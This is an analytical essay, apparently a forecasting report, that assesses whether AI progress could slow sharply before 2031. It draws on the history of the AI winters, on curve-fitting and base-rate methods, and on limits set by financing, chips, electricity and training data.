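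The historian Thomas Haigh doubts that this was a winter. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM), he points out that membership of the main American special interest group for AI grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, supposedly the worst years for the field. Mentions of AI in books rose throughout the 1970s. He thinks the cuts hurt a few elite laboratories, whose members later wrote the field's history.

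Membership figures are a better measure of interest than of funding, so they can't show that funding held up. But the National Research Council also found that DARPA's payments to its three main AI universities hardly fell. The field as a whole seems to have grown in these years, although machine translation and British AI lost most of their funding.

### The expert-systems bust

Nobody seriously disputes that the second AI winter happened. It followed a boom in expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules taken from interviews with specialists. The best-known one, XCON, worked out which parts a customer's computer order needed. Its owner, Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), claimed that XCON and a related system saved over $40 million a year.

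Governments also invested in AI. Japan launched its Fifth Generation project to build computers that could reason and converse, and American researchers used the fear of Japan to win public money. In 1983 DARPA promised $1 billion over ten years for its Strategic Computing programme, which was supposed to produce a self-driving army vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a battle-management system for the navy.

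At a 1984 conference, the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case for the next five years. Autonomous vehicles would fail to roll, Japan would give up, the start-ups would collapse, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He called this unlikely, but most of it had come true by the end of the decade, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM.

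The market for Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run the main programming language of AI, collapsed first. Cheaper general-purpose workstations overtook them around 1987 and wiped out an industry worth about half a billion dollars. DARPA gave up on its self-driving vehicle at the end of that year. Japan's project ended in 1992 without reaching its main goals.

Expert systems were useful but costly to maintain. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Companies had bought the software to replace scarce experts, but running it required hiring specialists who were also scarce. The programs also failed on anything slightly outside their rules.

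The size of the fall depends on the measure. US federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, so it was still growing after the winter supposedly began. DARPA's spending on basic AI research fell from $44 million to $36 million in 1988, and the budget line that later included it fell from $35 million to $22 million between 1991 and 1996. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and took until the early 2010s to recover, according to Haigh's *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. By 2010, books mentioned AI less than a third as often as they had at the peak. Haigh therefore describes a slump of two decades rather than the conventional six years.

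The usual explanations for both winters are exaggerated promises, weak hardware, and software that broke easily. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) argues that mathematical limits on the methods of the time also left the field vulnerable, although they did not cause the winters by themselves.

### Did AI itself stop improving?

Speech recognition kept improving through both winters:

- In the late 1970s, an IBM program with a vocabulary of 1,000 words took about an hour to decode one sentence.
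- By 1984, IBM could handle 5,000 words reliably, though a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence.
- In 1988, the start-up Dragon Systems demonstrated an 8,000-word system on a personal computer, for speakers who paused after every word.
- In 1997, Dragon sold a program that transcribed continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

The IBM group succeeded by dropping hand-written grammar rules and calculating which words were likely to follow one another. IBM didn't call this AI, and neural networks also advanced under other names. In 1986, researchers published an influential method for training networks with several layers, and ten years later banks were using a neural network from Bell Labs to read cheques.

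The approach that stalled had attracted most of the money. The most ambitious attempt to continue it was Cyc, a project to write down enough everyday knowledge that a computer could learn the rest by reading. Cyc now holds 30 million rules, but it never reached that point.

Expert systems themselves survived. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, lists four leading companies that specialised in them, none of which still exists, but rule-based processing became an ordinary feature of database software. The National Research Council cites a 1997 estimate that more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems were in use.

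No common measure like the Epoch Capabilities Index existed during the AI winters, so nobody can calculate whether the overall rate of progress fell by half. Progress might well have been faster with more money, because neural networks needed large amounts of data and computing power, which few sponsors would pay for until the 2010s. Still, funding can collapse while capability keeps rising, so the number of AI winters is only indirect evidence about the chance of a sharp slowdown.

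### What happens when robot makers fail

Robotics suffered in both winters. Lighthill criticised robot research especially sharply, and DARPA moved money out of it, which hurt the Californian institute SRI and its pioneering mobile robot, Shakey. Yet robots did well in the middle of the long AI slump. Sony launched its robot dog Aibo in 1999, and within a few years iRobot, founded by the roboticist Rodney Brooks and his students, had sold millions of robot vacuum cleaners.

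More recent failures have been of companies and products:

| Robot or company | What stopped | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Honda's ASIMO | Honda ended development of the walking humanoid in 2018 and public shows in 2022 | Honda kept the technology and turned to more practical robots |
| Rethink Robotics | The company closed in 2018 after disappointing sales | Germany's Hahn Group bought its patents and trademarks, and its rival Universal Robots hired more than 20 of its staff |
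| SoftBank's Pepper | SoftBank paused production in 2020 after making about 27,000 | The French company that developed Pepper went into liquidation in 2025, and China's Maxvision bought its main assets |
| iRobot | The company filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, after a failed sale to Amazon and years of pressure from cheaper rivals | Its Chinese manufacturer and main lender, Picea, took it over |

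In each case the technology found a new owner or a new use, and some of Rethink's engineers went to a competitor. iRobot's vacuum cleaners kept working through the bankruptcy. Robots that depend on their maker's servers are more likely to fail when the company does. When the American company Embodied closed in 2024, its children's robot Moxie would have stopped talking if the company hadn't released software that let owners run their own server.

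These failures hardly affected overall robot use. The stock of industrial robots kept growing after Rethink closed, and the 2009 slump came from a worldwide recession. iRobot failed in a year when suppliers sold tens of millions of consumer robots, so its problem was losing customers to competitors.

Pepper is a more worrying precedent for humanoids. It had a human-like upper body on wheels, like some robots now counted as humanoids. Shops and banks bought thousands to greet customers, but many found little else for them to do. Most of today's humanoids still don't go to factories, so their rapid sales growth doesn't prove lasting demand.

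### The base rate of AI winters

The simplest estimate counts how often a winter began in years when one could have begun. From 1956 to 2026 there were 18 years before the first winter, 7 between the two and 33 since the second. That makes 58 years with two winters starting in them, a hazard rate of 2/58, or about 3.4% a year. Over five years the chance is

1 − (1 − 2/58)^5 ≈ 16%

Two winters in 58 years leave a very wide margin of error. Suppose that winters begin at random, at a constant rate. If the average were 0.24 winters per 58 years, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing two or more, and if it were 7.2, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing two or fewer. These limits correspond to rates of about 0.4% and 12% a year, so the chance of a winter beginning within five years could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 46%.

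The answer also depends on what counts as a winter:

| What counts | Winters begun | Years at risk | Chance per year | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two conventional winters | 2 | 58 | 3.4% | 16% |
| Only the later one, lasting from 1987 to 2010 | 1 | 47 | 2.1% | 10% |
| Both, plus the setbacks to machine translation in 1966 and neural networks in 1969 | 4 | 58 | 6.9% | 30% |
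| Only the years since 2012 | 0 | 14 | 0% | 0% |

The second row follows Haigh's history. The third shows how quickly the rate rises if a setback in one part of the field counts as a stall. Including more such setbacks would raise the rate further, and there is no obvious point to stop.

The zero in the last row is the least informative number in the table. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, 14 years without a winter are compatible with a yearly chance of up to 19%, or 66% over five years. A Bayesian estimate that initially treats all yearly rates as equally plausible gives 25% over five years, and the other common neutral prior gives 14%. If we discard everything before 2012 because the field has changed so much, the estimate depends mostly on the prior.

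The two AI winters may not be independent. *NLP Meets the World* (2025) summarises an account by the computer scientist James Hendler, who says that cuts in US government funding in the 1970s helped cause the winter in the 1980s. The risk of another winter is also unlikely to be constant, because a field has to attract a lot of money before it can lose it. Both winters followed years of rising expectations, so the risk is probably higher than average during a boom like the present one.

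### How far the comparison holds today

AI now attracts far more investment than it did in the 1980s. Senator puts commercial investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985 and corporate investment in AI at more than $252 billion in 2024, which is over 80 times as much even after inflation. Early AI depended on a handful of government sponsors because it had little to sell, so one sceptical official could do a lot of damage. Today's AI companies have hundreds of millions of users, and their revenue has often beaten expectations. According to *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, OpenAI reportedly expected in early 2023 to earn $1 billion in 2024, and it earned several times that.

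The same essay, written in 2023, argues that both winters happened mainly because AI failed to produce impressive results, and that investors would have kept funding it, even in a recession, if the results had been good. It gives the example of self-driving cars, which badly missed their deadlines but still attracted more than $12 billion in investment in 2021.

But useful technologies can also attract too much money. Investment in internet companies crashed after 2000 even though the number of internet users kept growing. The essay defines an AI winter as a fall of at least half in yearly worldwide investment in AI, so a similar crash could count as one even if people kept using AI. From the 2024 level, investment would only have to fall to $126 billion, which would still be far more than in the 1980s.

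Generative AI has some uncomfortable similarities with expert systems. Senator notes that expert systems often handled only a small part of a professional's job, so they did little for overall productivity. Medical diagnosis, for example, takes up a small part of a doctor's day. He also cites an MIT finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilot projects were failing, although 78% of organisations were using AI for something. Companies have borrowed heavily to build data centres, and they need revenue to keep growing quickly to justify the cost.

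A freeze like that of the 1990s, when start-ups could hardly raise money for anything called AI, looks less likely than the base rate suggests. The same isn't true of a halving of investment, because spending has risen so far that companies could cut it deeply and still have a large and profitable business.

Such a cut would probably slow gains in capability more than the earlier AI winters did. Research on neural networks continued through the long slump because small university groups could do it cheaply. The leading models of 2026 come from companies that spend billions of dollars on computing, and small university groups can't take over that work if the money runs out.

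## Can the shape of a growth curve show when it will slow?

Early data can't show when growth will slow, because a curve that is about to flatten looks almost the same as one that will keep rising. In February 2026, three researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons and concluded that growth had already begun to level off. The next AI models scored several times higher than the curve allowed. Past rates of progress are still useful for forecasting, provided the margin of error widens for dates further ahead.

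### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and later flattens. The most common kind is the logistic curve, which rises towards a ceiling L:

growth = k × y × (1 − y/L)

Here y is the current level and k is the initial growth rate. While y is tiny compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. The curve is steepest at half the ceiling, its inflection point, and then starts to level off.

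The table compares three quantities that start at 1 and have the same initial growth rate, which doubles the first one every year:

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After three years, the highest value is 7% above the lowest, so a measurement error of 10% would hide the difference. After ten years, the highest value is 11 times the lowest.

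Estimating the ceiling from early data is just as hard. Suppose a quantity measures 1 in the first year and 2 in the second, and a forecaster fits a logistic curve to these and the third year's measurement. If the third measurement is 3.8, the ceiling is 20. If it is 3.9, the ceiling is 40, and if it is 4.0, there is no ceiling. A 5% error in one measurement can therefore change a forecast of unlimited growth into one with a ceiling of 20.

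*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that this problem affects sigmoids in general. Early data contain a lot of information about the growth rate and very little about the ceiling, and the reverse is true after the inflection point. More data may not help, because some sigmoids are exactly exponential up to half their ceiling. Even unlimited perfect measurements from the first half would fit any higher ceiling equally well. Similarly, if the first buyers of a new product are enthusiasts who behave differently from everyone else, their purchases provide no information about when the wider public will stop buying.

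Fitted curves also tend to put the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, too close to the present. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and fitted a new logistic curve as each day's cases came in. The estimated inflection point kept moving forward with the date of the forecast until the real one arrived, so a forecaster relying on those fits would have repeatedly predicted that the epidemic was about to slow.

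Real forecasts have gone wrong in the same way. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and many others have since predicted an imminent peak, but production kept rising. In July 2020, a peer-reviewed paper forecast that covid would peak that October and infect 14.12 million people in total. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times that many cases.

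*Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, warns that software for fitting logistic curves often sets the ceiling too low. It recommends trying several fits that weight the data points differently. It also describes a study by Debecker and Modis, who fitted 35,000 S-curves to simulated data to estimate the uncertainty in such fits. Their tables give the margin of error for a ceiling, based on the noise in the data and how much of the curve the data cover.

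### A test on AI in February 2026

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons, which measure AI progress by how long the tasks that models can do take people. It used the 15 models that led the field at release, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The best-fitting logistic curve had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before publication. METR's own earlier sigmoid fit had put the inflection point far in the future.

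The sigmoid fitted the data much better than METR's exponential curve, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. But the comparison was unfair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. METR fitted its curve to the logarithm of the time horizon, so that a 10% error counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. Ge and colleagues fitted theirs to the time horizon itself and compared both curves on that measure.

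Their choice gives the newest models nearly all the weight. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimate GPT-4's horizon at four minutes. An error of 10% on a two-hour horizon is 12 minutes, three times GPT-4's entire horizon. A few models from the last year or so therefore largely determined where the curve bent.

Ge and colleagues also offered a reason to expect a plateau. They split a model's time horizon h into two parts:

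h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is what a model can do without reasoning at length, "reasoning" is what it gains from being trained to reason at length, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Each part follows its own sigmoid. On this account, base models improved exponentially until about 2023 because companies made them larger and trained them on more data, but then this became too expensive. Reasoning models arrived in September 2024 and kept the total rising. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning.

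Ge and colleagues also proved that several sigmoids multiplied together can look like one long exponential. As one technology levels off, the next is at its steepest, and the combined curve flattens only after the last one has passed its inflection point. In that case, whether AI slows depends on whether another advance as large as reasoning comes along in time, a question they left to others.

They had too few models to set some aside for testing, so they judged each curve on the same data they had used to fit it. They called continued exponential growth plausible and said they aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast.

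### What happened next

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. The best models in the spring of 2025 had time horizons of just under two hours, so the simple sigmoid must have levelled off at around four hours.

Claude Opus 4.5, which isn't among the 15 models in the fit, had probably passed that ceiling before the paper came out. Two weeks earlier, METR (2026) published a note that put its time horizon at more than four hours. METR then measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in the same month as the paper, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns in the note that people overstate the precision of these measurements, but the last two would have to be too high by a factor of three or more to fit under the ceiling.

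METR's long-run trend was also too low. If the time horizon had doubled every seven months from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, it would have reached only about five hours by February 2026. Doubling every four months would have brought it to about ten hours, much closer to the measured 12.

The two-part model has not failed as clearly. Its projection stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattens, but METR's chart ends with Mythos in May, too early to show whether the plateau came. The Epoch Capabilities Index showed no sign of a plateau up to September 2026. *Position*, the version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, still states in its abstract that the inflection point has passed.

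Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They estimated how hard each task was for AI and compared this with how long it took people. Among tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

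Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth in METR's series has been exponential. But their result means that some early doublings took less progress than later ones, and that the doubling time could lengthen simply because models have reached a range where difficulty rises faster with task length.

### Other slowdowns that forecasters expected too soon

Scott Alexander replied to Ge and colleagues in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He agrees that every exponential must eventually flatten, because no process can grow forever. But he objects to people using this fact to predict that a trend will flatten just when they are looking at it.

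He gives two other examples. Energy forecasters expected the growth of solar power to level off year after year, and it kept growing. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would soon fall more slowly, but in many countries they went on falling at the same pace. (South Korea's may finally have levelled off last year.)

Alexander chose these cases because the forecasts were very wrong, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail. He also gives the airspeed record as a case in which progress did level off. The record rose through several generations of engine, each replacing one that had reached its limits. It then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because no government or company wanted to pay for anything faster.

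This speed record shows that steep growth can end without any sign in the shape of the curve. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the record rose by an average of 16 mph a year until 1956 and by 129 mph a year after that. The last record in its data dates from 1976, only 20 years after progress sped up eightfold.

Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. For example, an engineer could have worked out how fast an engine can go, and an economist could have predicted that no country would pay for a better one. He argues that anyone who expects AI to level off should either offer a model of this kind or use a rule meant for cases of complete ignorance.

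### The Lindy estimate

That rule is the Lindy estimate, which uses how long something has lasted as the only evidence of how long it will go on. It assumes that we are observing the process at a random moment in its life. If a trend has lasted seven years and will end within the next two, we must be in the last two-ninths of its life. The chance of arriving in that part is two-ninths, or 22%. In general, if something has lasted a years, the chance that it ends within t more is

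t / (a + t)

Alexander gets his 22% by dating the present era of AI from 2019, when companies began to scale up language models. He admits that this date is somewhat arbitrary, and other starting points give very different results:

| Start of the trend | Age in years | Ends within two years | Ends within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, when the deep-learning boom began | 14 | 13% | 26% |
| 2019, when scaling began | 7 | 22% | 42% |
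| April 2024, when growth in the Epoch index sped up | 2.6 | 43% | 66% |

The formula can't show which row is right, because that depends on what counts as the same trend. Judging this takes the kind of knowledge the rule was supposed to replace.

Under this estimate, a trend that has lasted a years has a chance of a/(a + t) of lasting more than t further years. The chance is 50% when t equals a, so the median remaining time is as long as the trend has already lasted. The mean remaining time is infinite, because the chance falls so slowly as t increases. A seven-year-old trend, for example, has a 1% chance of lasting more than another 693 years. Alexander's statement that a process will "on average" continue for as long as it already has is therefore true of the median but not the mean.

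"Ending" here means any change in the trend, including a speed-up like the one in April 2024. If slowdowns and speed-ups were equally likely, the 43% in the last row would mean only about a 22% chance of a slowdown within two years, and not every slowdown would halve the rate.

Robots are a good test of the method because much more is known about them. The first factory robot started work in 1961, so robots have been in factories for 65 years. The chance that they disappear within the next five is then

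5 / (65 + 5) ≈ 7%

This is implausibly high, because even if all production had stopped at the end of 2025 and robots lasted only eight years, more than a million industrial robots would still be in use at the end of 2031. The Lindy estimate doesn't account for robots already in use, just as it doesn't account for human biology when it gives a 90-year-old an even chance of reaching 180.

It can also err in the other direction. In 1976, after 73 years of airspeed records, it would have given only a 6% chance that the records would stop within five years, but they had just stopped. One surprise doesn't refute an estimate of 6%, but it shows that a long run of records gives little assurance that more will follow.

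For AI, the Lindy estimate is at best a rough starting point. People know a lot about what progress in AI costs and depends on, and that knowledge should count for more than the age of the trend.

### A forecast with a margin of error

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, use the history of a technology without looking for a ceiling. They treat its cost as a random walk with drift. If y is the natural logarithm of the cost, then each year

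y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when the cost falls, and n is a random shock. The shocks add up. If a product fails to get cheaper for two years, a random walk means its cost is then expected to fall at the usual rate from its new level, rather than catch up as it would under a fixed trend line.

To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the latest value and add τ times the average past change. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, give the expected squared error in its simplest form:

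K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term, τ, comes from unpredictable future shocks. The second comes from estimating the drift slightly wrong, an error that grows with every year of the forecast.

The cost of solar panels fell by about 10% a year, K was 0.15 and m was 33. The formula gives a typical error of about 16% for a forecast one year ahead, 43% for five years and 72% for ten. A shorter history increases the error. With 20 years of data, the bracket for a five-year forecast is 5 + 25/20, or 6.25. With two years of data, which is about how long the Epoch index has been rising at its present rate, the bracket is 17.5 and the typical error is about 1.7 times as large.

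Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and many industrial chemicals. They made 6,391 forecasts from points in the past, each using the previous six years of costs to predict costs up to 20 years ahead, and compared them with what happened.

The errors grew with how far ahead the forecasts looked, as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, which the simple model doesn't allow for. When Farmer and Lafond let part of each shock carry over into the next year, the predicted errors matched the real ones well. They could then describe the errors for all 53 technologies with a single distribution. They found no significant bias in forecasts of up to 11 years, but in the longest forecasts, progress was slightly slower than predicted.

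Some of these technologies changed course. The forecast errors include those changes, which were not large or common enough to make the forecasts useless. This is better evidence than a list of famous mistakes, because Farmer and Lafond made every forecast the data allowed, whether or not it turned out well.

The sample still favours technologies that kept improving. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over the whole period, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A technology that improved for a few years and then stalled for decades could have been dropped for the same reason. The real chance of a stall is therefore probably higher than their results suggest.

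Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how often a fast-improving technology slows sharply. For transistors, μ was −0.50 and K was 0.24. Over two years, the expected fall in the logarithm of the cost is 1.0, with a typical error of

0.24 × √(2 + 4/37) ≈ 0.35

For progress to run at less than half its usual rate, the fall would have to be at least 0.5 smaller than expected. A shortfall that large is about 1.4 times the typical error and should occur in about 8% of two-year periods if the errors follow a normal distribution. The same calculation gives 21% for memory chips, which improved almost as quickly but had more erratic costs, with a K of 0.38. Runs of bad years would raise both percentages.

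These percentages don't apply directly to AI, because they describe costs, whereas the Epoch index measures capability on its own scale. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also tend to have larger shocks, so AI progress might be as erratic as that of memory chips. But the index has risen very steadily since September 2024, which suggests a lower percentage. Even so, a sharp slowdown over two years would not be extraordinary for a technology that is improving quickly.

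### Sudden jumps and new abilities

A random walk with modest shocks does not account for sudden leaps. AI Impacts looked for leaps in 38 technological trends and measured the size of each leap in years of progress at the earlier rate. Twenty trends had at least one leap of ten years or more. Ten events, including the first nuclear weapons and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, clearly brought more than a century of progress in at least one trend.

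AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain leaps, so its results are an upper limit on how common leaps are elsewhere. It found them often in features such as the size of ships, but found none in the strength of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network whose success in 2012 set off the deep-learning boom, didn't put image recognition more than ten years ahead of its earlier trend either, though that trend covered only two years.

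Several leaps came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. In 1987 a new material raised the record temperature for superconductivity by as much as 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7. Book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it. A rate of progress can therefore change abruptly, but these examples are little evidence about slowdowns, because AI Impacts was searching for sudden progress, not sudden stops.

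Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolation has a more basic weakness. It works fairly well for tasks that AI can already partly do, but badly for those it can't do at all. AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do left out programming, mathematics and image generation, which were among AI's most important abilities by 2025. Extending the trends in that table would have predicted a better version of the AI of 2016.

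For tasks that are still out of reach, Erdil, then at Epoch AI, prefers to start from the human brain. The brain does everything people can do with about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and companies can already afford that much computing power. They still lack a learning method as good as the brain's. Erdil assumes that finding one could take as little computing as AI developers have already used in total, which is somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations, or as much as 10⁴⁵, with each tenfold step in that range equally likely. He expects the total used to grow a thousandfold by 2030. That would cover three of the 15 to 19 steps, giving about a 20% chance of finding the method by then, which he halves to about 10% to allow for errors in the model.

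The resulting 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030 depends heavily on the assumption that each step is equally likely, which nothing in the brain's biology directly supports. Erdil himself thinks the true chance is higher, because a company can make up for a worse learning method with more computing power.

Extrapolating the Epoch index over two years is reasonable by Erdil's standard, because the index consists largely of tasks that models can already do in part. There were no good benchmarks for robots when Erdil was writing, and he expected that any such benchmark would give very low scores. A straight line through those scores might put capable robots decades or even centuries away, but he thinks such a forecast would be worthless because scores on new tasks rarely rise in a straight line.

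## Could money, chips, power or data run short?

Money is the limit most likely to slow AI before the end of 2031. Leading companies have been tripling or quadrupling their spending on computing every year, which can't go on much beyond 2028. But progress would slow sharply only if spending stopped growing for about two years and the search for better methods also suffered.

### Money

AI companies spend most of their money on compute, the computing power they use to train and run their models. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

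At that rate, Anthropic would be spending about $640 billion a year by autumn 2028 and $2.6 trillion by autumn 2029. In Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, analysts expect the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, to invest $1.2 trillion together in 2028 and $1.1 trillion in 2029. Fourfold growth must therefore end by about 2028, unless the analysts are far too cautious. They have been before, raising their forecast for 2026 from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July (The Next Web, 2026).

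Investors could end it sooner. The Decoder reports that infrastructure spending at the five biggest hyperscalers was growing by about 70% a year while their operating cash flow grew by 23%, so spending was on course to exceed cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. AI companies are borrowing heavily to fill the gap. Reuters' *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* reports more than $500 billion of new AI-related debt in 2026.

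Lenders have become choosier since October. A bond's spread is the extra interest it pays compared with a safe benchmark, and over three months the typical spread rose by:

- 0.15 percentage points for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft
- 1.18 points for data-centre projects
- 1.78 points for Oracle, which has a lot of debt for the cash it generates
- 5.57 points for CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, whose unsecured bonds now yield about 17.5%

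OpenAI depends more on investors' patience than the cloud giants do. Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) cites a report that the company will burn $45 billion this year and $40 billion in 2027. *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026) puts its cash at more than $100 billion at the end of September. But the 2027 forecast assumes that revenue will triple, from $35 billion to $105 billion. If revenue only doubled and costs stayed as planned, OpenAI would burn $75 billion that year, and it would need new funding to get through a second year like it.

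Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) makes the case against an early shortage of money, tracing nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the expansion. In the largest deal, a separate company borrows from investors, buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the loan, and if they stop, the chip company Broadcom covers much of the loss, up to a reported $29 billion. Investors charged 5.75% on most of the debt with this protection and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without it, so some were willing to take the risk that Anthropic would stop paying.

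Such guarantees are weakest when lenders need them most, because if demand for AI collapsed, Broadcom would lose sales and have to cover a customer's debts at the same time. Epoch AI published its analysis in August, before the bond sell-off, but the sell-off has barely affected the richest companies. Money probably won't be the main limit for those companies before 2028, though some data-centre builders are already short of it.

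### Chips and memory

An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Epoch AI finds that this memory makes up 63% of the cost of AI chip components, up from 52% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the supply of memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, limited AI chip production in 2025, but the supply of processors did not.

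Epoch AI estimates that total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites 3.3-fold. Leading developers can increase their compute faster than this only by taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI thinks the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

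If they started with exactly half of the world's AI compute and increased their share of it through 4.2-fold annual growth in compute, roughly the long-run rate for training, they would be using all of it sometime between mid-2027 and the end of 2028. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as chip production allowed.

Better designs can make the supply of chips go further. By Epoch AI's measure, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year that raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Google's chips offer an alternative to Nvidia's, and the total compute of the Google chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

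In late November the market briefly seemed to have too many chips. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus, and 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%* (2026) says long-term rents for some of Nvidia's best chips fell by 30–40% within weeks. It attributes the fall to a new US export order, which left more chips on the American market, and to expensive loans and construction delays, which reduced demand.

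NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* attributes the 30–40% figure to a single unnamed executive and reports that another described a discount of up to 20%. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out such chips, says prices for large training clusters are still rising. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to 25 October was 103% higher than a year earlier. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that some customers renewed leases on older chips at up to twice the original price.

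A few weeks of falling rents are weak evidence that the boom is ending. If chips are piling up because there are no finished buildings to put them in, construction and power are the tighter limits. Cheaper chips would also help any developer that still had money to spend.

### A conflict over Taiwan

A war or blockade around Taiwan could cut off most new AI chips at once. TSMC, which makes processors for both Nvidia and Google, manufactures them mostly there, and a replacement factory would take years to build. AI services would continue on existing chips, but total compute would hardly grow.

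The leading developers could partly offset a shortage of new chips by renting existing ones from everyone else. If they went from half of the world's AI compute to all of it over two years, their compute would grow about 1.4-fold a year even if the world's total stayed flat, but they could do this only once.

Growth curves cannot predict when such a conflict would start, so it is better to treat it as a yearly risk. If the risk were, for illustration, 2% a year, the chance of a conflict within five years would be about 10%.

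### Electricity

A large data centre needs a high-capacity grid connection, which can take longer to get than the chips. The price of electricity matters much less. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and only $0.9 billion a year to operate, so its owner could pay double for electricity without ruining the project.

Late power can damage a project's finances, though. Reuters reports that delays in power transmission pushed the opening of a Chicago data centre into 2028, and the rating agency S&P then downgraded the bonds of the data centre's owner. Local opposition is another obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, about 11% of Vanguard's figure for hyperscalers' investment in 2026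 alone.

Companies' need for power is growing quickly. At Epoch AI's figure for building costs, the $1.1 trillion that analysts expect hyperscalers to invest in 2027 would pay for up to 29 gigawatts of new data centres, about the output of 29 large nuclear reactors. Power shortages already delay individual sites, but there is no reliable estimate of when they would hold back the whole industry.

Companies get round the delays by building in many places at once. Anthropic's expansion includes five sites from different developers, totalling 1.43 gigawatts. Some data centres generate their own electricity from gas. Nvidia and SpaceX have presented a computing system for data centres in orbit, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?*. Power shortages seem more likely to slow growth than to stop it.

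### Training data

People write new text much more slowly than companies add chips. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032.

Running out of new text would not necessarily stop progress. Developers can train on the same text several times, generate artificial examples or pay experts to write exercises. Reinforcement learning depends more on tasks with checkable answers than on web pages.

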